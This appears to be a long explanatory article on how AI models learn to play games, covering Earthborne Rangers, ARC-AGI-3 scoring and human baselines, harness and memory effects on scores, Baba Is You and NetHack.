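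The sequel keeps the basic rules and some of the characters of the first game, so much of the old advice still applies. A model released in September may also have read early discussion of the sequel. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes a small experiment from soon after the release, in which Claude played on a live stream one Friday night at a cost of $100. A new mechanic confused Claude, and it never tested how the mechanic worked. It could draw on years of online strategy discussion for a character carried over from the first game, but not for the new material.

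8e9f's Amber Eye had read nothing and needed millions of games to reach its 90% win rate, whereas Astra won nearly every run at the base difficulty without any practice games. Reading, together with whatever general ability Astra has, seems to have made it competent quickly, while practice brought Amber Eye close to the best human players.

### Practice at an obscure board game

Testing on a sequel limits what a model can have read about the game, and testing on an obscure game limits it further. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, partly because models are unlikely to have memorised it. The game consists almost entirely of cards and needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision shouldn't hold a model back.

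In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the model plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times. It knows that only the last two playthroughs count. Its score is the better of those two results, out of 21 objectives that it has to discover for itself. It gets the full rulebook, a card lookup tool, a map and a folder for notes, so it reads the rules but not other players' advice. If it improves over the ten playthroughs, it must have learned from playing.

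Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that the three models tested in July 2026 (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) scored about as well at the end as at the start, even when they played 30 games. Epoch AI expected the models' first games to be better than those of many inexperienced people, so pretraining probably helped them with the rules and with card games in general.

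Their main weakness was managing fatigue. When something tires the player's character, cards move from the player's deck to a separate pile. The day ends when the deck is empty, so losing cards leaves less time.

| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |

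These numbers fit a simple formula:

```
rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)
```

We would expect this if the player starts the day with 24 cards and draws one each round. Fatigue takes another 2.1 cards per round, so the cards run out after about 7.7 rounds (24 / 3.1). An expert loses so few cards to fatigue that the day lasts nearly twice as long, which leaves more time for objectives. The rulebook explains fatigue, so the models had this information, but they still pursued objectives recklessly instead of first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were tiring them.

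They also tried too few strategies. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are roughly 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 types of deck, counting by background, specialty and role. Every model used a single type for at least half of its exploratory playthroughs, and some never tried another. Newer models weren't better at this, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Claude Opus 4.8.

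#### Giving the models a guide

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. Like the earlier manual experiment, this test uses a known text that researchers can add or remove. The guide raised the models' scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, and all of them stayed far below the expert's 20.

Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, and it helped more. A model given general advice has to work out how to apply it in each new situation. A list of steps removes that work, much as AutoAscend's rules do. The greater benefit from the detailed guide is further evidence that the models of mid-2026 were limited more by their ability to use knowledge than by a lack of it.

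#### People and newer models

Epoch AI also recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, two of whom dropped out early. They played through a text interface built on the same software as the models' interface, and Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. It gave them information as close as possible to what the models had and strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. The best human score is 21, the maximum.

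By autumn, the frontier models' average score was above the median human's. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page of reports by Benjamin Ou. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card that lets the player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. The best human player had also exploited the card, while earlier models had used it without realising its potential.

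Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure learning in general, not whether a model finds "one weird trick". The ban hardly changed the scores of several other strong models in tests. It is a little unfair to ban a legitimate strategy after a model has found it. Finding the trick in a game with almost no useful advice online is better evidence of intelligence than playing a published strategy, though Astra may have noticed the card's power just by reading its text carefully.

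Epoch AI calculates a learning score to separate learning from a strong start. It runs the model once with ten playthroughs and once with two, telling it in the shorter run to score as high as possible right away, and subtracts the shorter run's result from the longer run's. A hypothetical model that gets 12 objectives in the longer run and 9 in the shorter one has a learning score of 3. A model that had read an excellent guide in training might get 18 both times, for a learning score of 0.

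In the summer, learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, several leading models gained 2 to 3 objectives, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 in one experimental setting. Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. In July, Epoch AI concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by what was in their training data, but within half a year the newest models had weakened the evidence for that.

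The model learns by taking notes, since it has no other way to retain specific information once the software has condensed its earlier conversation. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that models left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. It suggested requiring models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to test, but it agreed that the benchmark probably understates how much models could learn.

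The comparison with people is also inexact. A person can play the game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI subtracts people's average score in their first two playthroughs from their average in the last two. The participants knew that the early playthroughs wouldn't count, which may have lowered those scores and made human learning look larger than it was. If so, the newest models are even closer to people than the title of Ou's analysis suggests.

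## Can a puzzle game be designed so that prior knowledge does not help?

Epoch AI looked for a game that few people had written about, while the ARC Prize Foundation invented 135 new games for ARC-AGI-3, so a model could not have read about them before the benchmark existed. This mostly removes the advantage of knowing particular games. Players still use what they know about puzzles and video games in general, and the designers deliberately let some basic knowledge help.

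### What the designers removed

An ARC-AGI-3 game opens on a coloured grid. The player is told which actions are available, but not what they do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial without words, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught.

*ARC-AGI-3* limits its games to Core Knowledge, which here includes objects, geometry, agents with goals, and simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. The designers banned numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game is publicly identified only by a four-character code, such as ls20, because its real name might give away the goal.

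The games also had to be unlike existing video games and unlike one another. To compare two of its own games, the foundation asked whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If each separate solution takes 1,000 lines, the joint program would have to fit into 1,000. The test is lenient because it flags only games so similar that solving the second requires no extra code.

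Automated players then played up to a million random moves to check that luck was not enough. The foundation wanted random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, though it accepted easier first levels. For example, random play solves the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it has to send to the companies' servers. The other 55 are for its annual competition, and very few partners have access to them. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so a developer who studies the public set learns the format but little about what the test will require.

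### What a player still brings

The rules keep the two assumptions that seemed to help Dubey's players most: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. The benchmark removes what objects mean, which mattered less, so it tests how fast someone with the basic knowledge that most people share can learn, much as Chollet proposed.

The games also keep some video-game conventions. They have levels, and the first level of ls20 gives the player three lives. ARC Prize's developer documentation describes four of the actions as up, down, left and right, and people can play with the arrow keys. Anyone who has played a few computer games will press an arrow key and look for the shape that moves. This habit is not Core Knowledge, because infants don't have it.

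People and models also receive the game in different forms. A person sees a coloured picture, while a model gets each frame as text, with one code for each of the 4,096 cells and 16 possible colours. In this invented corner of a frame, a small block moves one cell to the right:

```
0 0 0 0 0 4        0 0 0 0 0 4
0 9 9 0 0 4   ->   0 0 9 9 0 4
0 9 9 0 0 4        0 0 9 9 0 4
```

This interface lies between pixels and named objects. The model never misreads a colour, and it can count distances exactly. But the grid doesn't mark the four 9s as one object, as OCAtari's list would. A person sees the block at once, while the model has to work out that its two halves belong together, because the lower half comes a full row of 64 codes after the upper half.

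### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, which compares the number of actions an agent took with the number a typical successful person took. Only moves in the game count, and a model may think for any length of time between them.

```
level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²     0 if unfinished, at most 1.15
game score  = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers
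```

The benchmark score is the average over all games. Squaring the ratio of human to agent actions penalizes wasted actions more heavily, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. Each level is weighted by its number because later levels require a better understanding of the game, and an agent may pass the first one by chance.

Suppose an agent finishes the first four levels of a five-level game. The numbers of all five levels add up to 15, and those of the four finished levels add up to 10.

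| Actions used, compared with the human | Score per finished level | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 1 | 10 / 15 = 66.7% |
| Twice as many | 0.25 | 2.5 / 15 = 16.7% |
| Ten times as many | 0.01 | 0.1 / 15 = 0.7% |
| Half as many | 1.15 | 66.7% |

The last row would come to 76.7%, but a second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels finished. Real games are longer than this example, and the public ones have 6 to 10 levels.

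Published descriptions differ on how the cap of 1.15 works. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps the ratio and then squares it, so a level could earn up to 1.32. The current documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, caps the level score at 1.15 after squaring. The change log for the foundation's software also shows this cap, which ARC Prize (2026) raised from 100% to 115% on April 14. The paper's summary gives 115% as the maximum for a level too, so its formula is probably a mistake.

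The difference affects how much an agent's strong levels can make up for a weak one. If an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels, then under the current rule it can use about 20% more actions than the human on the fifth and last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the paper's formula, it could use 68% more.

A very low score is a poor result, but it does not show that the model understood nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% in March. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using four times as many actions as a human, would score about the same (1/16 × 1/15 = 0.42%).

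### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. They got no instructions and could try each game once, for up to 30 minutes. Each person received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

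The human baseline in the score is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished each level. If four or five people finish, the baseline is the third-lowest count. Until April 14, the second-best player set it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck affected the old baseline too much, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution.

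"Humans solve 100%" means that at least two people finished each game. It doesn't mean that anyone finished all of them, or that most people finish a typical one. People played the public games 342 times and finished 145 times, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. OpenAI had a reason to look for a low figure, since it was explaining its own models' poor results, but the published data make the estimate plausible. Two things pull the average down:

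- Many players don't finish. In the eight-level game ar25, five of ten players completed every level, and the others stopped after 7, 6, 6, 5 and 0. Even if everyone had matched the baseline on each level they finished, the average score would have been about 74%.
- Many who finish are slower than the baseline. Ten people finished r11l, so the sixth-fastest sets the baseline on each level and up to four players fall short of it. Faster players can't make up for this, because no one can score more than 100% on a game.

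Both figures are correct, but they describe different things. A model's score comes from one player attempting every game, so 48% is the fairer comparison for a claim about ordinary people. The 100% supports only the narrower claim that at least some people can solve each game. Even that test is not very strict. If only one person in ten could solve a game, about a quarter of such games would still get at least two solvers among ten testers by chance.

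momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", a term for choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The criticism is right that the human 100% is a matter of definition. But momom2 also describes the score as nearly a binary test of whether an agent matches the best human, which is wrong, since the baseline is a median and an agent with twice the human number of actions still gets a quarter of the points.

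The foundation's earlier benchmark had the same problem. *ARC-AGI-2* used static puzzles rather than games, and its leaderboard listed a human score of 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the foundation's own paper implies a score of about 53%. It adds that people paid for a 90-minute session do best by skipping hard puzzles. The foundation noticed some of this behaviour in the ARC-AGI-3 tests and excluded the sessions of people who rushed through games. Others may have given up a little early undetected, which would make the human scores too low.

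### How knowledge can get back in

The foundation has good evidence that material from its older benchmarks entered at least one model's training. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 present puzzles as grids in which each number stands for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions mentioned neither the benchmark's name nor the colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, correct matches that it could hardly have guessed from the numbers.

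The private puzzles were new, so a model could recognise their format without knowing the answers. But the paper describes how a developer could make even new puzzles familiar. A model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the reasoning behind solutions that pass an automatic check. After millions of these, most test puzzles would be close to something the model had practised. The foundation believes this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not, but gives no direct evidence that any developer trained a model this way.

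That is why ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from the public ones. For the public games, prior knowledge can completely replace ability. The foundation released a program that replays recorded human moves and, according to the paper, scores 100% on all 25. (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what seems to be the same program, under the name "Human Intelligence Harness", at 95.3%.) The program learns nothing and would fail in any other game. By late July, three agents that outside developers had built for ARC-AGI-3 also reported between 99% and 100% on the public set. That month, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%. The three agents work out the rules while playing, but their developers could test and adjust them on the same games that produced the scores. The foundation never uses public scores on its official leaderboard.

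Secrecy gives the private games less protection against a developer who trains on thousands of invented games in the same style, which anyone can write with the foundation's software. The foundation also sends the semi-private games to outside companies every time it tests their models, although it requires the companies not to keep the data.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by tracking changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores. This works only if the foundation knows which set is harder, and its documents contradict each other. The paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult for people and AI, while the current testing policy calls the public games harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the paper's description, since it scored 13.3% on the public games with the official set-up, compared with its official score of 7.8%. One model can't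 settle the question, but the disagreement makes changes in the gap weak evidence of a leak.

### A model that needs fewer actions than people

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its best semi-private score was 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, compared with 62.7% with ARC Prize's minimal software. Six months earlier, no model had reached 1%.

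The strongest models now tend either to fail a game or to work out its mechanics and then use about as few actions as people do. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because it assumed that a model might solve a game but would need far more exploration. This is still true of agents that try everything.

Astra's notes give an idea of how it did this. It wrote down each game's rules in a shorthand it had made up. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colour codes of two moving parts. Astra had learned from human text how to write compact notation and plan with it. The designers could not remove this kind of prior knowledge, which is not specific to the game. Human testers had also spent years learning to reason about unfamiliar things.

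ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and a step towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, deterministic mechanics and fixed goals that the designers chose, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended.

The comparison also favours the model in two ways. People earned the $5 bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they made, so they had little reason to think hard before each one. Astra could reason at length before every move. At the setting used for the action counts, the semi-private run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, roughly 25 times what the foundation paid a person per game attempted. Astra needed less experience than people, which Chollet's definition of intelligence emphasises, but it used far more computation to get the most out of that experience.

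Training on similar games could explain part of the score, but we can't tell from the score how much. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Astra also won NetHack and found the strongest strategy in Earthborne Rangers at about the same time, and practice on small coloured grids would not have taught it to do either.

### Baba Is You: rules made of words

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle game Baba Is You makes language part of the puzzle. Its rules are written on the board in word tiles that the player can push. While WALL, IS and STOP stand in a row, walls block the way. If the player pushes one of these tiles out of line, the rule no longer applies and the player can walk through walls. The player can also make a new rule, such as DOOR IS WIN, and then win by touching the door.

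*Baba is LLM* (2025) connects the word tiles in *Baba Is You* to a distinction in philosophy between using a word and mentioning it. In "Paris is old" the word refers to a city, while in "'Paris' has five letters" it refers to itself. A WALL tile on its own is only a block to push, but in a sentence it changes what every wall on the board does, so a player has to keep both roles in mind.

In *Baba Is AI*, Cloos, Jens and colleagues (2024) used a simplified version of the puzzle game Baba Is You to test whether models could combine rules in new ways. They gave the models nearly everything that ARC-AGI-3 withholds. The instructions explained the words and how to form a rule, and the models also saw ten example pictures with their winning plans. They then saw one picture of a new puzzle and wrote a plan from three ready-made steps (break a rule, make a rule or go to an object), without having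 to move any tiles themselves. A complete plan might be to break "wall is stop", make "door is win" and go to the door.

GPT-4o made no mistakes when it only had to find the winning object, even with an irrelevant object and an irrelevant word on the board. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash all did worse when the board also contained a complete but irrelevant rule. They did poorly when the test required them to break one rule and make another in the same plan, after examples that showed how to do each. On the hardest boards Gemini 1.5 Flash got 20% right, GPT-4o 17% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%, but the results varied so much that these differences mean little. Some plans referred to objects that weren't on the board, and others treated a clear path as blocked.

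Paglieri and colleagues included 40 Baba Is AI puzzles in BALROG and described each board in text, including the rules currently in force. A model no longer had to notice which tiles lined up to know the rules, so the original and BALROG versions test different things under the same name.

Newer models can play the original *Baba Is You*. Migdał and Grabowski extracted its levels and rules and let models play through typed commands (*Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight introductory levels in every attempt and nearly all of the next stage. By August, four models had solved 14 of that stage's 15 levels, and all four had failed the same bonus level, Sunken Temple (Migdał, 2026, *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*). A Twitch streamer playing on the day of the game's release solved Sunken Temple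 and got through the levels about four times as fast as Fable 5. However, the streamer played the levels in order and could build on earlier ones, while the models started every level from scratch.

Baba Is You came out in 2019 and has plenty of published walkthroughs, so Migdał and Grabowski checked whether the models had memorised them. The instructions never named the game, but models recognised it from the board. Fable 5 searched all 522 winning runs for remembered solutions and found only one in which the model had recalled a walkthrough. That walkthrough was for the wrong level, and the model won by ordinary search. Gemini 3.5 Flash once misidentified a level as "Prison", applied the solution to "Prison" and failed. Remembering the game's mechanics did help, for example that the player wins at once if the same object is both YOU and WIN.

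An audit of written reasoning can miss knowledge that a model uses without mentioning it, but these results fit what happened in other games. Models gain more from knowing how a game works than from knowing the answers. In Baba Is You they also gain from knowing English, because the words "stop" and "win" describe what the tiles will do. Researchers could measure that gain by replacing the words with meaningless symbols, as in the masking experiments. A player would then have to learn what each symbol does by trial and error, which would make the game much more like ARC-AGI-3.

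GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly every Baba level it was given in the same month it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Its knowledge of English and of the game may account for some of this difference. But the Baba software also listed what had changed after every move, let the model undo moves freely and, in the second stage, kept its reasoning from one turn to the next. The official ARC-AGI-3 software discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

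## Why does one model get very different scores in the same game?

ARC-AGI-3's official software is one of many ways to connect a language model to its games. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had three very different scores on the same 25 public games.

| Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories | 38.3% |
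| Schema, a harness in which the model writes its own simulator of each game | 95.4% |

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same each time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that whenever Sol scored below 80 in a game, they ran the game again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. This somewhat inflates the top score, but it can't account for most of an 80-point gap.

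Much of the gap comes from memory. A language model retains nothing between requests, so before each move the harness sends it a block of text called the context, which is its only record of the game so far. An ARC-AGI-3 frame has 4,096 cells, so a few dozen frames can fill the context, and a game may take hundreds of moves. The harness has to drop some of the history, shorten it or store it where the model can look it up. Memory is therefore part of the interface, because it determines what the model can observe. Tools are also part of the interface. A model that can run code can do extra work between moves, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count that work as actions.

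### The launch rules and the Duke harness

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, its official test gave every model the same few sentences of instructions and no tools. The instructions told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win. The software carried out the action given at the end of each reply and passed the reply's text to the next turn.

The foundation wanted to know how a model copes with something nobody has prepared it for, like a person who arrives at the testing centre without having heard of the benchmark. If people who know the games build the harness, the score partly measures those people's intelligence. The foundation also argued that a future general AI would not need such help. Developers of special harnesses could report their scores on a separate community leaderboard.

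An experiment supported this policy. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search the record of its past actions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. In another game, bp35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

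The foundation concluded that models can perceive the grids well enough, since the same model nearly solved tr87 from the same kind of text. That is convincing, at least for tr87. It also concluded that a harness's success in games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't, but the evidence for this is mixed. The designers had not seen tr87 either, and the harness's success did carry over there, with a score of 97 points. bp35 was also hard for people.

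The foundation attributed the gain in tr87 to a "handcrafted strategy", but according to the Duke harness's own description, the harness mainly gave the model better access to its history.

### Reasoning that disappeared after every move

Official scores stayed very low for months. At the end of June, the best was 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8, according to sethkarten's *Continual Harness*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI was still puzzled by the low score because the same model had finished the role-playing game Pokémon FireRed. It examined Sol's attempts and found two problems with the official harness.

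Sol writes private reasoning before each visible reply. The harness kept the replies but deleted the reasoning after every move, so at the next move the model could see its past actions and a brief note, but not its plan. If it had worked out that a door opens only after the player touches a blue cell, and had not put this in its reply, it had to work it out again.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. That left room for at most 42 frames, so a model could lose its observations from an early level before it needed them on a later one.

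OpenAI kept the private reasoning from move to move and replaced the deletion with compaction, which condenses the older part of a long conversation into a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also produced only about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game afresh before every move. In one game where no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels. The 25-point gain is for both changes together, so it doesn't show which one mattered more.

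OpenAI was explaining its own model's poor result and advising developers to use the interface it sells. But neither change gave Sol any information about the games, so the extra points came from what the model had seen and worked out itself.

The news site The Decoder soon compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with the record of 30.2% by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while noting that OpenAI had not used the official test environment. The record was about four times Sol's 7.8%, so it probably also came from the semi-private games. If so, the two scores differed in both the harness and the games, and comparing them doesn't establish which model was better.

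### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features provided by the model's maker. For Astra, these preserved its private reasoning and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies.

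| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

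In the bottom row, Astra with the Standard harness oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model that does no private reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. The adapter also seems to help in ways other than preserving reasoning. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from its handling of long conversations.

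More memory also made the test cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter used about half as many tokens.

The 99.9% spread quickly, often next to Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its launch coverage made this comparison. Sol's score came from the older minimal test, so the closest fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. Astra therefore played much better than Sol even without the adapter, which added about 36 points at maximum effort.

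### Fair comparison or realistic use?

ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, one to compare models under the same minimal interface and the other to measure how well a model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it.

The case for a shared minimal interface is that it leaves fewer possible explanations for a difference between models' scores. If every company brings its own memory software, one model may beat another because its software writes better summaries. Outsiders can't check this, since the company's servers store the reasoning and write the summaries. ARC Prize also thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

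OpenAI argues that models should be tested as people use them, because its models are trained to build on their earlier reasoning and can do so in its products. A test that deletes the reasoning measures a situation few users will meet. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI. ARC Prize's human testers remembered their plans from one move to the next, so a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs.

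A minimal interface isn't neutral either, because some models depend more than others on what it removes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for three newer models with the Standard harness, and for two of them with the adapter. The third, Claude Fable 5.2, has another score in ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. That score is probably from the adapter, since the scores listed there for the other two models match their adapter scores.

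| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the Standard harness but trails GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter, so which model is best at ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness. The adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they hardly separate the models, which makes the Standard harness more useful for ranking them. The adapter is the better guide to whether a model can learn the games at all, and its scores show that all three evidently can.

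The line between a model and its harness is also moving. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that general ideas from outside harnesses would move behind the companies' own interfaces, as step-by-step reasoning had. The adapter is an example. In March, mostly outside researchers worked on managing a long history, but by September ARC Prize could test a form of history management that came with the model.

### The model's notes and the designer's advice

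Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses contains facts about the games, but other harnesses may include advice. Stored information is memory if the model saw it during play or worked it out, and prior knowledge if a person wrote it, even if it is in a file called "notes". Only information from a person adds to the priors in Chollet's formula.

Suppose that stepping on a grey tile in a game reverses the arrow keys. If the model can save a note such as "grey tile reversed my controls on move 31", it doesn't have to rediscover the effect later. A harness that includes the warning "watch out for tiles that change the controls" spares the model the initial discovery, which is what the game was meant to test.

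Many harnesses fall between the two because they give advice on method. Schema requires the model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened and plan moves inside it. This strategy applies to every game of this kind, but it doesn't include facts about a particular game, such as where the exit is. Retrodict, an entry on ARC Prize's community leaderboard, similarly requires the model to check each guess about the rules against the recorded history before it makes a real move. It scored 99.9% on the public games.

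An agent with memory and tools can still score low without good advice. In May ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, to the games and gave it memory and code tools, and it scored 5.2% on the public set. An April entry called TELL, which collects confirmed knowledge in one file during a single long conversation, scored 43.9%. The entries may have used different models, so this is only a rough comparison.

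### A complete record and the tools to search it

The Duke researchers then tested memory in a more controlled way. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary coding agent, a language model that can read and write files and run programs. At each turn the model sees the current board and may save its own notes. PRO-LONG adds a log file in which the software records every action, the plan behind it and the resulting board, without summarising any of it. The log can grow to 320,000 lines, far too many to read, so the model writes short programs to search it.

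With at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% on the public games over five runs without the log and 41.2% over five runs with it. The other models gained about as much. Both versions of the agent had the same model, tools and instructions about the games, so the log is the only likely cause of the difference.

Fox and colleagues then gave the agent the log but took away most of its tools, and returned them step by step.

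| What the agent could do with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search for text patterns | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than the agent with all the tools and no log. Python made the largest difference. With it, a model can search hundreds of boards and find, for example, exactly which cells changed each time it pressed the space bar. In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator, replayed every recorded action through it, and corrected the simulator's rules wherever its board differed from the real one.

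Notes mattered much less once the agent had a log. When the researchers deleted the agent's own files after every turn, its score with the log hardly changed (40.7%), but its score without the log fell to 19.9%. Without the log, the agent had been spending more than half its tool calls managing files. Cutting the context to about a quarter of its usual size didn't lower the score with the log either.

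The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show everything that matters. In m0r0, where the player controls two blocks in a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In g50t, "rewinding" creates ghosts that repeat the player's earlier routes, so the player has to plan around moves made much earlier. Scores were high with or without the log in sb26 and cd82, where the board shows nearly all of the puzzle.

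Even this harness includes some advice. Its roughly 30 lines of instructions tell the model that most games limit the number of steps, and suggest looking for connected regions and guessing which are the player, the walls and the goals. The official instructions include none of this advice. The agent without the log got the same advice, so the advice can't explain the 17-point gain, but it may partly explain why both agents scored far above GPT-5.5's official score of 0.4%. A rival harness, which Fox and colleagues call WorldModeler, has about 600 lines of instructions. It scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5 in a single playthrough, about four points more than PRO-LONG, and used nearly six times as many tokens.

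#### Chance and the limit on moves

A model's score can vary a lot even with the same harness. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs with PRO-LONG, but it scored 60.1% when Fox and colleagues took its best result in each game. We would expect a gap like this from chance alone. A model that solves a game half the time averages 50% on it, but has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two tries and a 97% chance in five. A best-of-five score therefore can't be compared with a single run's score.

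The number of moves allowed also matters. Fable 5 with PRO-LONG scored 82.1% with a limit of 500 moves per game and 97.4% with a limit of 2,000. Both scores are the better of two runs. The official test stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

Fable 5's average of 97.4% over 25 games leaves a total shortfall of only 65 points, so it must have scored at least 35% in every game, including bp35, where the earlier Duke harness had scored zero. Running bp35 cost $298, roughly a fifth of the cost of the main run. The result shows that a zero with one harness and one model was weak evidence that harnesses couldn't help on bp35. It doesn't show that better memory solved the game, because the model had changed as well as the harness.

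### Five lives in one dungeon

In NetHack, an agent can also use a complete log to carry lessons from one game to the next. Fox and colleagues gave each agent a "lifetime" of five consecutive games, all started from the same seed. The agent kept its log after the hero died, and before each new attempt it got a reminder to use what it had learned. They used BALROG's progression score to measure how far each hero got.

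The table shows the best progression reached in the five games, averaged over 10 lifetimes for GPT-5.6 and 15 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1% | 11.3% |

The log helped only a little in the first game of a lifetime, when there was no earlier game to learn from, but its advantage grew over the following games. Several lifetimes with the log began with one or two games below 5% and later reached 20% to 40%, while most lifetimes without it stayed near the bottom. The highest score in any game was 40.8%.

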